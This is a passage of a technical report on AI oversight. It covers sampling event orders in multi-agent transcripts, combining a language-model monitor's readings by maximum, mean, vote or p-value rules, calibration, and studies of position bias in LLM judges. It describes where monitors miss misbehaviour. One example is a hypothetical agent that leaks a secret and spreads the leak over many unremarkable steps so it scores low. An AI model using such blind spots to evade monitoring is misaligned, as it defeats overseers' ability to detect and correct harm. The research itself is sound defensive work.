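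Chistikov, Majumdar and Niksic (2016) point out in *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* that finding the exact minimum number of orders is NP-hard in general, and that even approximating it is hard. They also show that two orders suffice whenever the dependencies form a tree, however many events it has. One order explores the branches from left to right and the other from right to left, finishing each branch before starting the next. A run has this shape if the main agent starts subagents and receives nothing back from them. The same method works if the main agent waits for all its subagents before continuing, because the program can list the subagents in one sequence and then in reverse. It may fail when results come back one at a time while the main agent keeps working, but one order per agent still suffices.

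Random sampling is a poor way to cover pairs. If agents A and B are independent, B's last event comes before A's first only in the order that lists all of B's events first. When each agent has ten events, choosing the next agent by coin toss produces that order once in 1,024 draws on average, and drawing uniformly from all possible orders produces it far less often.

Coverage of this kind suits taking the maximum of the monitor's verdicts. If the monitor flags every order in which some event y comes before a concurrent event x, it will flag at least one of the chosen orders, but possibly only one. With five agents, one flag among five readings falls short of a majority and may not raise the mean above the threshold.

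### Longer patterns

Some faults depend on the order of more than one pair. Suppose a monitor flags the run only if b1 comes between a1 and a2. This happens in 3 of the 10 valid orders of the invented run, but in neither of the two that cover every pair.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) measures the difficulty of a bug by the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantee it will appear. One constraint is enough for a bug that appears whenever one thread reads a variable before another has set it. The b1 pattern needs two, because b1 must come after a1 and before a2.

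Their scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the available thread with the highest one. To find bugs that need d constraints, it also picks d − 1 random steps in advance. When it reaches one of these steps, it moves the running thread to a priority below all the starting priorities. For a program with at most n threads and k steps, each run finds the bug with a probability of at least

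1 / (n × k^(d − 1)).

With one constraint, the probability is at least 1/n, because the right thread only needs to get the lowest priority. Giving a random thread the lowest priority is the counterpart of holding back one agent at a time. Each further constraint requires a priority change at the right step, which multiplies the bound by 1/k.

Burckhardt and colleagues state their theorem for programs that the scheduler runs again each time. But they represent a program as a set of possible schedules, so the argument should also apply to the valid orders of a recorded run. For three agents and 300 events, the guarantee would then be 1/3 for one constraint, 1/900 for two and 1/270,000 for three. To be 95% sure of showing the monitor a given pattern, an operator would need 8 readings for one constraint and about 2,700 for two.

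These are worst cases, and in practice the scheduler often did much better. In a million runs of PBZIP2, a file compression program, the scheduler triggered a known bug about 70% of the time, against a guaranteed minimum of 0.01%. Neither running the program repeatedly under heavy load nor inserting random delays ever triggered the bug. Burckhardt and colleagues say the gap exists because a bug can often arise in several ways. In a work queue implementation, the scheduler found the bug in only 0.2% of runs.

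Chistikov and colleagues instead look for a set of orders that is certain to include every valid arrangement of any d events in at least one order. They call such a set a d-hitting family. They count the events in a pattern, whereas Burckhardt and colleagues count the constraints, so a single ordered pair has depth 2 for Chistikov and depth 1 for Burckhardt. The number of orders in the smallest 2-hitting family equals the order dimension.

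For three events, the cost rises sharply. If an event is concurrent with a chain of n others, it can fall into any of n + 1 gaps, and the family needs a separate order for each gap. In the invented run, b1 is concurrent with all three of A's events, so at least four orders are necessary. Four are also enough:

- a1 a2 a3 b1 b2 b3
- b1 a1 a2 a3 b2 b3
- a1 b1 a2 b2 a3 b3
- a1 a2 b1 b2 b3 a3

In a real run, one agent's event could easily be concurrent with 100 steps of another, and covering all triples would then take at least 101 readings. Chistikov and colleagues construct much smaller families of orders for trees with short chains of dependencies. For a balanced tree with n events, the number of orders needed to cover all triples grows only with log n. Their construction helps little with agents, because each agent's steps form one long chain.

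Both approaches rest on the observation that many software bugs depend on the order of a few events. Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model monitor's score does too. It could instead depend on the arrangement of dozens of events, none of which matters much alone.

### Distance and place in the text

A set of orders can include both orders of every pair of concurrent events and still leave related events far apart. Suppose two independent agents, A and B, take 100 steps each. Two orders, one with all of A's steps first and one with all of B's first, are enough to cover both orders of every pair. But a50 and b50 have 99 other events between them in each. A monitor that detects connections only between nearby events would miss a connection between these two in both orders.

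Random interleavings do better here. About 6% of all interleavings of these two agents put a50 and b50 next to each other, so 20 orders drawn uniformly at random include at least one such interleaving about 69% of the time. The operator must choose between constructed orders, which guarantee that every pair appears both ways round, and random ones, which often bring events from similar stages of the two agents' work close together.

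The operator would need many more orders, at least 51, to put every step of A next to every step of B at least once. There are 10,000 such pairs, and each order of the 200 events has only 199 adjacent pairs. A hundred orders are enough if the program alternates between the agents and gives one of them a different head start each time.

An event's position in the transcript also matters if a monitor gives more weight to the beginning or the end. Holding back one agent at a time also helps with this, because it puts each of that agent's events as late as the partial order allows. In the invented run, however, a1 can never come later than second, because four other events depend on it. Covering both orders of every pair also does not guarantee that an event will be tried in the many middle positions of a long transcript.

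Fixed rules can handle distance between events because they name the events in advance. Ang and Mathur, for example, define a data race as two conflicting accesses that are adjacent in some valid order, and a program can search for such an order. Nobody knows beforehand which events a language model needs to see together. If a first reading raises a vague suspicion about two events, a program could list every event that either one depends on, then the pair, then the rest. For a2 and b2 this gives a1 b1 a2 b2 a3 b3. A score from such an order is not comparable with scores from random orders, because the program chose the order to make the connection easy to see.

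## Statistical theory: rare signals, false alarms and calibration under maximum, mean and vote

The best way to combine several readings depends on how many orders reveal the problem and how strongly. The maximum works well when a few orders give a strong signal, and the mean works well when most orders give a weak one. A fair comparison needs the same false alarm rate throughout, so each rule needs its own threshold for each number of readings.

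### Detection at a fixed threshold

The made-up monitor flags 4 of the 10 valid orders of the invented run, so one reading detects the leak with probability 0.40. The maximum misses a problem only if every reading does. If p is the share of orders that raise a flag, the maximum of K independent draws detects the problem with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The table compares this with a majority vote for different values of p. The invented run is the 40% row.

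| Share of orders that raise a flag | Maximum of 5 | Majority vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% |

At a fixed threshold, voting improves detection only if more than half the orders raise a flag. If fewer than half do, scoring the run in more orders makes a miss more likely.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, study the same limit for models that answer mathematics and science questions. As the number of answers grows, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, right or wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, accuracy on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition levels off at 90.0%, because the most frequent answer to the remaining problems is wrong. Adding votes from a weaker model, which reaches 73.0% alone, raises the limit to 93.3%, because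 the two models fail on different problems. Similarly, the invented monitor's vote settles on "pass" as it reads more orders. A second monitor that makes different mistakes might change that result.

### False alarms

Suppose each reading of a harmless run has a 1% chance of raising a flag, independently of the other readings. The maximum of five readings then flags 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of harmless runs. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% per run, the operator has to raise the threshold until a single reading flags about 0.2% of harmless runs.

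A majority vote of five would flag about one harmless run in 100,000. The operator could therefore lower the alarm threshold until each reading flags 10.6% of harmless runs, and the vote would still flag only 1%.

One rule between the maximum and the majority is to require at least two flags out of five. It detects the leak in the invented run with probability 0.66 and flags 0.1% of harmless runs, compared with 0.40 and 1% for a single reading.

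These figures assume that all harmless runs are equally likely to raise a flag. In practice, some look more suspicious than others. An agent that deletes old logs on its user's instructions may look suspicious in every order, while an agent that only reads documentation may never look suspicious. For any one run, readings of independently drawn orders are still independent. But across many runs, readings of the same run are correlated, because a run that is flagged once is more likely to be a suspicious-looking one and to be flagged again.

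Throughout the next table, a single reading flags 1% of harmless runs and 40% of harmful ones, and only the way the flags are spread across runs changes.

| Runs | Where the flags fall | Maximum of 5 | Majority vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | All runs, in 1% of readings | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Harmless | 2% of runs, in half their readings | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Harmless | 1% of runs, in every reading | 1.0% | 1.0% |
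| Harmful | All runs, in 40% of readings | 92% | 32% |
| Harmful | Half the runs, in 80% of their readings | 50% | 47% |
| Harmful | 40% of runs, in every reading | 40% | 40% |

When readings of the same run are correlated, the maximum adds fewer false alarms and fewer detections than it would if they were independent. If the readings always agree, every rule gives the verdict of a single reading and the extra calls are wasted.

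The false alarm rate of one reading does not determine the rate of five combined readings, so the operator has to measure it by reading each of a set of harmless runs five times, applying the combining rule, and counting the flags.

### Comparing rules at equal false alarm rates

A higher threshold also reduces detections, so the maximum's 92% and the vote's 32% in the invented run cannot be compared fairly. A simple model compares both rules at the same false alarm rate. Each reading of a harmless run gets an independent score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful run, a certain share of the orders reveals the problem, and the scores of those orders rise by a fixed number of standard deviations. The other orders score like harmless runs. Each rule in the table has a threshold that flags exactly 1% of harmless runs.

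| Orders that reveal the problem | Rise in their scores | One reading | Maximum of 5 | Mean of 5 | Majority vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 9% | 14% | 46% | 32% |
| 40% | 3 | 31% | 71% | 57% | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% | 62% | 37% | 14% |

The mean detects more than three times as many harmful runs as the maximum when every order carries a weak signal. But if only a fifth of the orders carry a signal and it is strong, the maximum detects far more of them than the mean or the vote, and the vote detects fewer than a single reading does.

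In the middle row, the vote beats a single reading even though only 40% of the orders reveal the problem, because the vote uses a lower threshold. It counts a reading as a flag from 1.25 standard deviations upwards, whereas a single reading has to reach 2.33. At the lower threshold, nearly all of the revealing orders raise a flag, and a tenth of the others do so by chance, so 45% of all orders raise one. The vote requires flags from more than half the orders at the threshold in use, and refitting that threshold can change how many orders raise a flag.

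How much refitting helps depends on how harmless runs score. The invented monitor gives 0.3 to the orders in which it misses the leak, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag all ten orders. That threshold would cause no false alarms if harmless runs scored 0.1, but it would flag every harmless run if they also scored 0.3.

The thresholds also change with K. In the model, the threshold for the maximum rises from 2.33 with one reading to 2.88 with five and 3.35 with 25, while the threshold for the mean falls from 2.33 to 1.04 and 0.47. An operator who tunes a threshold with five readings and later adds more has to retune it to keep the false alarm rate from drifting.

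### Strong signals in few orders, weak signals in most

Suppose a share p of the orders are revealing, meaning that they raise the score by δ standard deviations. The mean of K scores then rises by p × δ on average, while its noise shrinks to 1/√K, so the mean works when p × δ × √K is large. The maximum works when at least one score comes from a revealing order, which requires K × p to be well above 1, and that score stands out from the highest harmless score, which lies near √(2 ln K) when K is large.

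Statisticians have worked out exactly where detection becomes impossible. In the usual formulation, a fraction K^(−β) of the scores rises by √(2r ln K), so that β measures how rare the signal is and r how strong. If β is below 1/2, the mean eventually detects the signal. Above 1/2 the signal is too rare for the mean. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the boundary for these rare signals:

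- β = 1/2 + r, if r is at most 1/4
- β = 1 − (1 − √r)², if r is between 1/4 and 1

For signals rarer than this, every test fails as K grows. The maximum works all the way to this boundary only in the second case. For a weaker signal, with r = 0.09, it works only up to β = 0.51, although detection is possible up to β = 0.59.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) introduced a statistic, called higher criticism, that reaches the boundary in both cases without requiring r or β. It uses each score's p-value, which is the probability that a harmless run would score at least as high. In harmless runs, a share t of the p-values should be at most t. At each level t, higher criticism takes the observed share of p-values that are at most t, subtracts t, and divides by the standard deviation expected by chance, √(t(1 − t)/K). The test statistic is the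 largest value over all levels. It can be large because of one extreme score, as the maximum can, or because of a modest excess of fairly high scores.

The theory describes the limit as K grows, and five readings are far from that limit. It also assumes that the readings are independent. A harmless run that looks slightly odd in every order produces fairly low p-values throughout, which would count as strong evidence under higher criticism. An operator could still compute the statistic and set its threshold using harmless runs, but the optimality result would no longer apply.

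No rule is best for every kind of signal. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) cites a classical result that, for independent tests, any rule whose result moves in one direction with each p-value is the best possible against some kind of signal. Choosing a rule therefore means guessing what kind of signal to expect, which for transcripts is the share of orders in which a monitor notices a given kind of misbehaviour.

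### What outlier detection suggests

Programs that search data for outliers, such as fraudulent payments, often combine the scores of several detectors. In *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles*, Aggarwal and Sathe compare averaging the scores with taking the maximum in terms of bias and variance. Variance is the part of the error that changes with chance details of the procedure, and bias is the systematic part that remains. Averaging reduces variance. The maximum can reduce bias, because it keeps the high score of a detector that finds an outlier even when the others miss it, but it also keeps the largest random error.

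Experimental results match this only loosely. *DCSO* (2019), which presents a method for choosing detectors separately for each data point, cites Aggarwal's finding that averaging brings limited gains, while the maximum is riskier but can bring larger ones. Its own tests favour averaging the scores first and then taking the maximum of the averages. *LSCP* (2018), which presents a closely related method, favours taking the maxima first and then averaging them, on the grounds that averaging first lowers the high scores and a later maximum can't restore them. But the average of maxima doesn't always do better than the plain maximum. On one of the *LSCP* datasets, it scored 0.752 and the plain maximum scored 0.785.

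An outlier ensemble usually combines different detectors, whereas scoring a run in several orders uses the same monitor each time. Averaging over orders removes the variation due to order and rereading. Neither the mean nor the maximum helps with a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor misses in every order.

### Combining readings with a guarantee

The calculations so far need a model of how the readings are related. Some rules, which also start from p-values, keep the false alarm rate below a limit however the readings are related. To get the p-values, the operator collects n harmless runs and has the monitor read each one once, in an order drawn the same way as for new runs. If m of these runs score at least as high as a new reading, that reading's p-value is (m + 1)/(n + 1). For a harmless run that resembles the collected ones, the probability that a reading's p-value is α or less is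 at most α.

Count a reading as a flag if its p-value is at most q, and suppose each reading is a flag in at most a share q of harmless runs. With K readings, a harmless run then gets at most K × q flags on average. It follows that at most a share K × q/k of harmless runs can have k or more flags. To keep this limit at 1% with five readings, q has to be 0.2% if the rule requires one flag and 0.6% if it requires three.

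The argument doesn't depend on independence, so it holds however strongly the readings are related. But the guarantee requires a vote of five to set q at 0.6%, whereas independent readings would allow 10.6%.

Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas show in *Combining exchangeable p-values* (2024) that essentially all the known rules of this kind come from the same argument, with the simple count replaced by other ways of weighting small p-values. The rule for one flag, the Bonferroni method, multiplies the smallest p-value by K. The rule for k flags multiplies the kth smallest by K/k, which is about twice the median when k is half the readings. Vovk and Wang, in *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012), study the arithmetic mean, which must be multiplied by 2. Hommel's rule chooses k from the data, which requires a further factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, or 2.28 for five readings.

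The next table applies four of these rules to two runs. In run X, one reading has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5. In run Y, all five readings have 0.004. A run is flagged if the rule's result is at most 0.01.

| Rule | Counterpart | Run X | Run Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × smallest | Maximum | 0.005, flagged | 0.020 |
| 5/3 × third smallest | Majority vote | 0.83 | 0.007, flagged |
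| 2 × mean | Mean | 0.80 | 0.008, flagged |
| Hommel | Chooses k from the data | 0.011 | 0.009, flagged |

Only the counterpart of the maximum flags the run with a single striking order. Hommel's rule misses it narrowly.

A coarse scale, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, weakens these rules further because the monitor's scores often tie. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) notes that tests with few possible results tend to be conservative, meaning they raise fewer false alarms than the limit allows and detect less. If 3% of harmless readings score 7 or more and 0.1% score 8 or more, an operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate has to set the threshold at 8, where the rate is only 0.1%. Having too few harmless runs can also prevent detection. With five readings and a 1% limit, the Bonferroni method needs a p-value of 0.002, which requires at least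 499 collected harmless runs.

### Do sampled orders meet the assumptions?

The readings of a run are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. This holds when a program draws every order at random in the same way and the monitor reads each one in a fresh call, even if the program never repeats an order. Readings of orders built by holding back one agent at a time may not be exchangeable, because each order holds back a different agent. Gasparin and colleagues point out that shuffling the p-values before combining them makes them exchangeable. Each p-value still has to be valid on its own, so the operator would have to compare the reading of a constructed order with readings of harmless runs written in the same kind of order.

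Exchangeability doesn't help the maximum, mean or vote, because these rules ignore the order of the p-values. Randomly shuffling any set of p-values makes it exchangeable, and the shuffle doesn't change the result of such a rule. So if the rule is valid for exchangeable p-values, it is valid for any p-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) likewise concludes that exchangeability cannot lower the factor of 2 for the mean.

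Rules that use the sequence of p-values can do better. One such rule averages the first m p-values for each m up to K and doubles the smallest average. In an example with three p-values and a 5% limit, a sequential version of the median rule raised detection from 51% to 62%.

Such rules also let the operator stop early. Someone who keeps drawing orders until one raises a flag takes the maximum over an unlimited number of readings. If readings are independent and each has a 1% false alarm rate, 63% of harmless runs would be flagged within 100 readings. Under the sequential rule for the mean, the chance that a harmless run ever reaches the 1% limit is at most 1%, however long the operator continues, but the verdict depends on which reading came first. Computing the orders with a secret key fixes that sequence and prevents anyone from redrawing the orders until a convenient verdict appears.

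Komiyama and colleagues stop early for a different purpose: their program stops sampling once the answers so far give strong evidence of which one is the true majority. This saves calls when the answers agree. It limits the risk of misjudging the majority but gives no bound on false alarms.

In simulations with 100 p-values and a 5% limit, Gasparin and colleagues found that the ranking of the rules almost reversed between weakly and strongly correlated p-values. Bonferroni did well when the p-values were nearly independent. They recommend the sequential median rule for strong correlation, and the sequential version of Hommel's rule when the strength of the correlation is unknown. The signal was equally strong in every p-value, so the simulations don't cover the case where only a few orders reveal it.

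### Maximum of group means

A mixed rule averages readings within groups and takes the maximum across the groups. *SMAD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find anomalies in measurements over time, such as a building's power consumption. It groups detectors by the kind of anomaly they target, for example brief spikes or lasting shifts. Averaging within a group reduces the noise of single detectors, and taking the maximum prevents the other groups from diluting a spike that only one group can detect. With the same detectors, this rule was more accurate than a weighted mean of all of them.

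For transcripts, a natural group is several readings of the same order. This example uses the normal model again, with ten readings, a 1% false alarm rate, and 40% of the orders raising the score by 2 standard deviations. All the noise is rerun noise.

| Use of ten readings | Detection |
|---|---|
| Ten orders, maximum | 44% |
| Ten orders, mean | 55% |
| Five orders read twice, maximum of the five means | 66% |
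| Two orders read five times, maximum of the two means | 63% |

For a plain mean, reading every order once gives the lowest variance. For a maximum, rereading can justify the extra calls because it keeps a single reading that is high by chance from raising a false alarm. Rereading helps less if the order itself causes harmless runs to score high, since it doesn't remove that error.

Different groups can also contain different kinds of orders, such as random orders in one and orders built to put two suspicious events together in another. Their scores are not directly comparable, but the operator can standardise each group's scores against those of harmless runs ordered in the same way and then take the maximum.

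### What the combined score means

A monitor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the readings it gives a probability of 0.3 come from harmful runs. Combining calibrated readings usually produces a score that is not calibrated.

Taking the maximum raises a run's score even when nothing about the run has changed. The highest of five independent normal scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, and the highest of 25 is 1.97 above it. If the readings of a run have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the maximum of five is about 0.42 on average.

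The mean errs in the other direction. Suppose half of all runs are harmful, and each reading is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A calibrated monitor then reports a probability of harm of 0.8 or 0.2. If two readings both give 0.8, their mean is 0.8, but the probability that the run is harmful is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. The mean is too low because it doesn't count the agreement between readings as additional evidence.

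Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging distinct calibrated forecasts always produces a miscalibrated one. The reason takes a few lines. Let Y be 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a harmless one, let m be the mean of the K readings, and let V be the average variance of the readings within a run. Calibration implies that the average of Y × s_k equals the average of s_k² for each reading. Averaging over the readings gives

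Cov(Y, m) = Var(m) + V.

The best straight line for predicting Y from m therefore has a slope of 1 + V/Var(m). When the slope is above 1, the true probabilities are more extreme than the means, so the means are underconfident. If all the readings of each run agree, V is zero and averaging causes no underconfidence.

An overconfident monitor can benefit from the same effect. In the next table, each reading is again right 80% of the time, but the overconfident monitor reports 0.95 or 0.05.

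| Readings that report the higher value | True probability of harm | Mean, calibrated monitor | Mean, overconfident monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 of 2 | 94% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 3 | 98% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 of 3 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The mean of two readings from the overconfident monitor happens to be almost perfectly calibrated for these numbers, but the mean of three is underconfident.

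A vote share estimates the share of orders in which the monitor raises a flag, so it isn't a probability of harm either. In the invented run that share is 0.4, yet B leaks the secret in all ten orders. Even unanimous flags can be mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and all five readings agree on a flag for half of the harmful runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Two thirds of the unanimously flagged runs are then harmless.

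### Recalibration on held-out runs

An operator can convert the combined score into a probability of harm using runs with known outcomes that were not used to tune the monitor. The monitor reads each run K times, with the same order sampling, aggregation rule and any early stopping as in deployment. The operator then fits a curve from the combined score to the observed frequency of harm. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency never falls as the score rises, but needs more data than logistic regression.

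The curve holds only for the K at which the operator fitted it. In the table above, a mean of 0.95 from the overconfident monitor corresponds to 80% with one reading and 98% with three. The curve lets the operator read the mean as a probability, but if it always rises, it leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged and so cannot improve detection at a given false alarm rate.

Harmful runs are likely to be scarce. If a rule detects 7 of 10 harmful runs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 35% to 93%. If it detects 70 of 100, the interval is 60% to 79%. Scoring each of the ten runs five times yields 50 scores, but the interval hardly narrows because there are still only ten runs. Harmless runs are easier to collect, but confirming a low false alarm rate takes many of them. If a rule flags 10 of 1,000 harmless runs, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate is 0.5% to 1.8%.

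Developers can stage harmful runs to get more examples, but this makes harmful runs far more common in the data than in use. Suppose half of the held-out runs are harmful and the fitted curve gives a run a 0.9 probability of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one run in 1,000 is harmful in use, the operator has to multiply these odds by 1/999, and the probability drops to 0.9%. The correction assumes that real misbehaviour gets the same scores as staged misbehaviour. An agent that spreads a leak over many unremarkable steps may score much lower, and developers could not detect this from the staged runs.

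## Experiments on judges that compare answers in both orders

Since 2023, researchers have tested the simplest form of the remedy, in which a language model compares two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. Using both orders cancels a constant preference for one position. It can also make the verdicts more accurate, depending on the judge, the data and the rule for combining two verdicts that disagree.

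### Where swapping comes from

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chat models, and had language models judge the answers. To measure position bias, they showed the judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1 for only 24%. Zheng and colleagues proposed counting a win only if an answer wins in both orders, and a tie otherwise. They also suggested assigning positions at random, which takes one call per pair and evens out the bias over many pairs, though not within a single pair.

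In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT as the judge and could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by choosing the order of the answers. To reduce this effect, they averaged each answer's numerical score over both orders. They also had the judge write its reasons before scoring, and sampled several judgements. Together, these changes raised accuracy against human verdicts by 9.8 points for GPT-4 and 14.3 points for ChatGPT.

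Averaging the scores from both orders can give a different result from declaring a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10. With answer A first, it gives A a 9 and B a 6. With B first, it gives A a 7 and B an 8. The averages are 8 for A and 7 for B, so A wins. The tie rule uses only the two verdicts, not the size of the scores, so the result is a tie because each answer won once.

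The tie rule reduces the number of wrong choices, but also the number of right ones. For example, a judge that never declares a tie itself might pick the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the two readings are independent, both pick the better answer in 54% of pairs and the worse one in 4%. They disagree in the remaining 42%, which become ties. When there is a winner, it is the better answer 93% of the time. But if a tie counts as an error, accuracy is 54%, compared with 75% for a single reading in a random order.

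*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced permutation self-consistency, a method for ranking longer lists. It shuffles a list several times, has the model rank the items after each shuffle, and looks for the ranking that disagrees with the model's rankings on the fewest pairs of items. This improved scores on sorting and search tasks by up to 18% for GPT-3.5 and up to 16% for Llama 2 70B.

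### How often judges change their verdicts

Newer judges still change many verdicts when the answers swap places. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. A win in one order and a tie in the other also counted as inconsistent.

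They then tested thirteen judges on 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of clearly different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences in quality were small. The table gives the share of inconsistent pairs for some of the judges and for a group of 20 graduate students, who judged a sample of 50 questions.

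| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% | 46% |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% |

A different student judged each order, so the human figures include disagreement between people and are not directly comparable with the models' figures. The models' figures combine the order effect with rerun noise, because Feng and colleagues ran every judge at its default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They repeated the whole test ten times with two models and found almost the same overall rates each time, but individual verdicts could still have changed from run to run.

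The steep rise between the two sets suggests that order matters most when the evidence is nearly balanced. If the same is true of monitors, their scores would vary most between orders on borderline runs, which are already the hardest to judge correctly.

Consistent judges also tended to be accurate. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between inconsistency and error rate was 0.80 on one benchmark with known answers and 0.89 on another.

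Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, inconsistency fell by 16%. A panel of three different models helped less, lowering inconsistency on the hard set from 25.0% for its best member to 24.5%. An operator could give a monitor one fixed checklist for all readings of a run, although the effect on interleaved transcripts is unknown.

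### What declaring a tie gains and loses

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias, including the tie rule, in five judges. It used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench with human verdicts, of which 24% were ties, and 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the reference verdict when it read one order, and when it read both and declared a tie if its two verdicts differed.

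| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

On MT-Bench, only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the study's 20 comparisons. On LLMBar, every judge did worse, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama were significant even after the correction. Soumik's text gives the losses as 3 to 13 points, but his results table gives 1.5 to 11.1.

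The results differ between the two benchmarks because, apart from rerun noise, the rule can change a verdict only into a tie. It can therefore raise agreement only on pairs that people also called ties. MT-Bench has many of these, and most of the judges rarely chose a tie without the rule. GPT-4o called 4% of the pairs ties when it read one order and 21% with the rule, close to the human figure of 24%.

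LLMBar has no ties, so the rule gets a pair right only if both readings pick the better answer. Its accuracy therefore can't be higher than that of either reading alone. The judges would have lost accuracy on LLMBar under this rule if swapping the answers changed any correct verdict.

These results don't show that reading both orders is harmful. Soumik counted only the judges' verdicts, even when a prompt also asked for scores, so his study did not test averaging. His accuracy figures also treat a tie on LLMBar the same as choosing the worse answer. A person who reviews the ties can recover some of the lost accuracy, but this takes extra work.

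A better prompt made disagreement less common. With a minimal prompt, the tie rule produced ties for 33% of Claude Sonnet 4's pairs on MT-Bench. When the prompt also required step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ties fell to 12% and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. But on LLMBar, Claude did best with step-by-step reasoning in a single order, at 87.0%, while the longer prompt with swapping reached 78.0%. An operator might improve a monitor more by refining its prompt than by running additional orders.

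Soumik also measured position bias directly, by showing judges two identical answers. The share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second was at most 0.04 for every judge. But when the answers differed, swapping their order raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 points. Some of that rise may be noise between reruns. A judge can also favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, which leaves its average bias close to zero even though many of its verdicts depend on the order.

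He ran the judges between April and June 2025, and newer models may behave differently. But the argument about LLMBar does not depend on the model.

### Ties that hide a real difference

A judge can also miss real differences when its instructions tell it to ignore a bias. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied the preference for answers that display citations. They gave three judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had source labels and similar formatting. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, the version with citations won 86% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.5, 51% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47% by DeepSeek V4-Flash. When strictly instructed to ignore citations, all three judges declared a tie every time, which is the right answer for such pairs.

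The researchers then built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a necessary reasoning step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. The table shows how often each judge preferred it under three of the study's five instructions.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
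| Judge correctness first, then completeness, and ignore citation style | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The last row is unsurprising because its instruction practically demands a tie. The middle row is more informative. Its instruction explicitly allows the judge to prefer the more complete answer, but Claude and DeepSeek still declared a tie in more than a fifth of the comparisons. They almost never chose the worse answer, so a check that counted only wins by the answer with citations would have found nothing wrong.

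In another 100 pairs, the answers differed so little that at least one of the two people called a tie in 96 of them. Declaring a tie on these pairs reflects real uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider a tie correct for equivalent answers and reasonable for borderline ones, but a loss of information when people agree that one answer is better.

Disagreement between readings of a transcript is just as ambiguous. The run may be borderline, the monitor may have misclassified a harmless run, or there may be a real problem that the monitor detects in only some orders. The number of disagreeing readings doesn't distinguish these cases. An operator who takes disagreement as a sign that a run is safe will miss the real problems, for the same reasons that a majority vote misses problems flagged in only a minority of readings.

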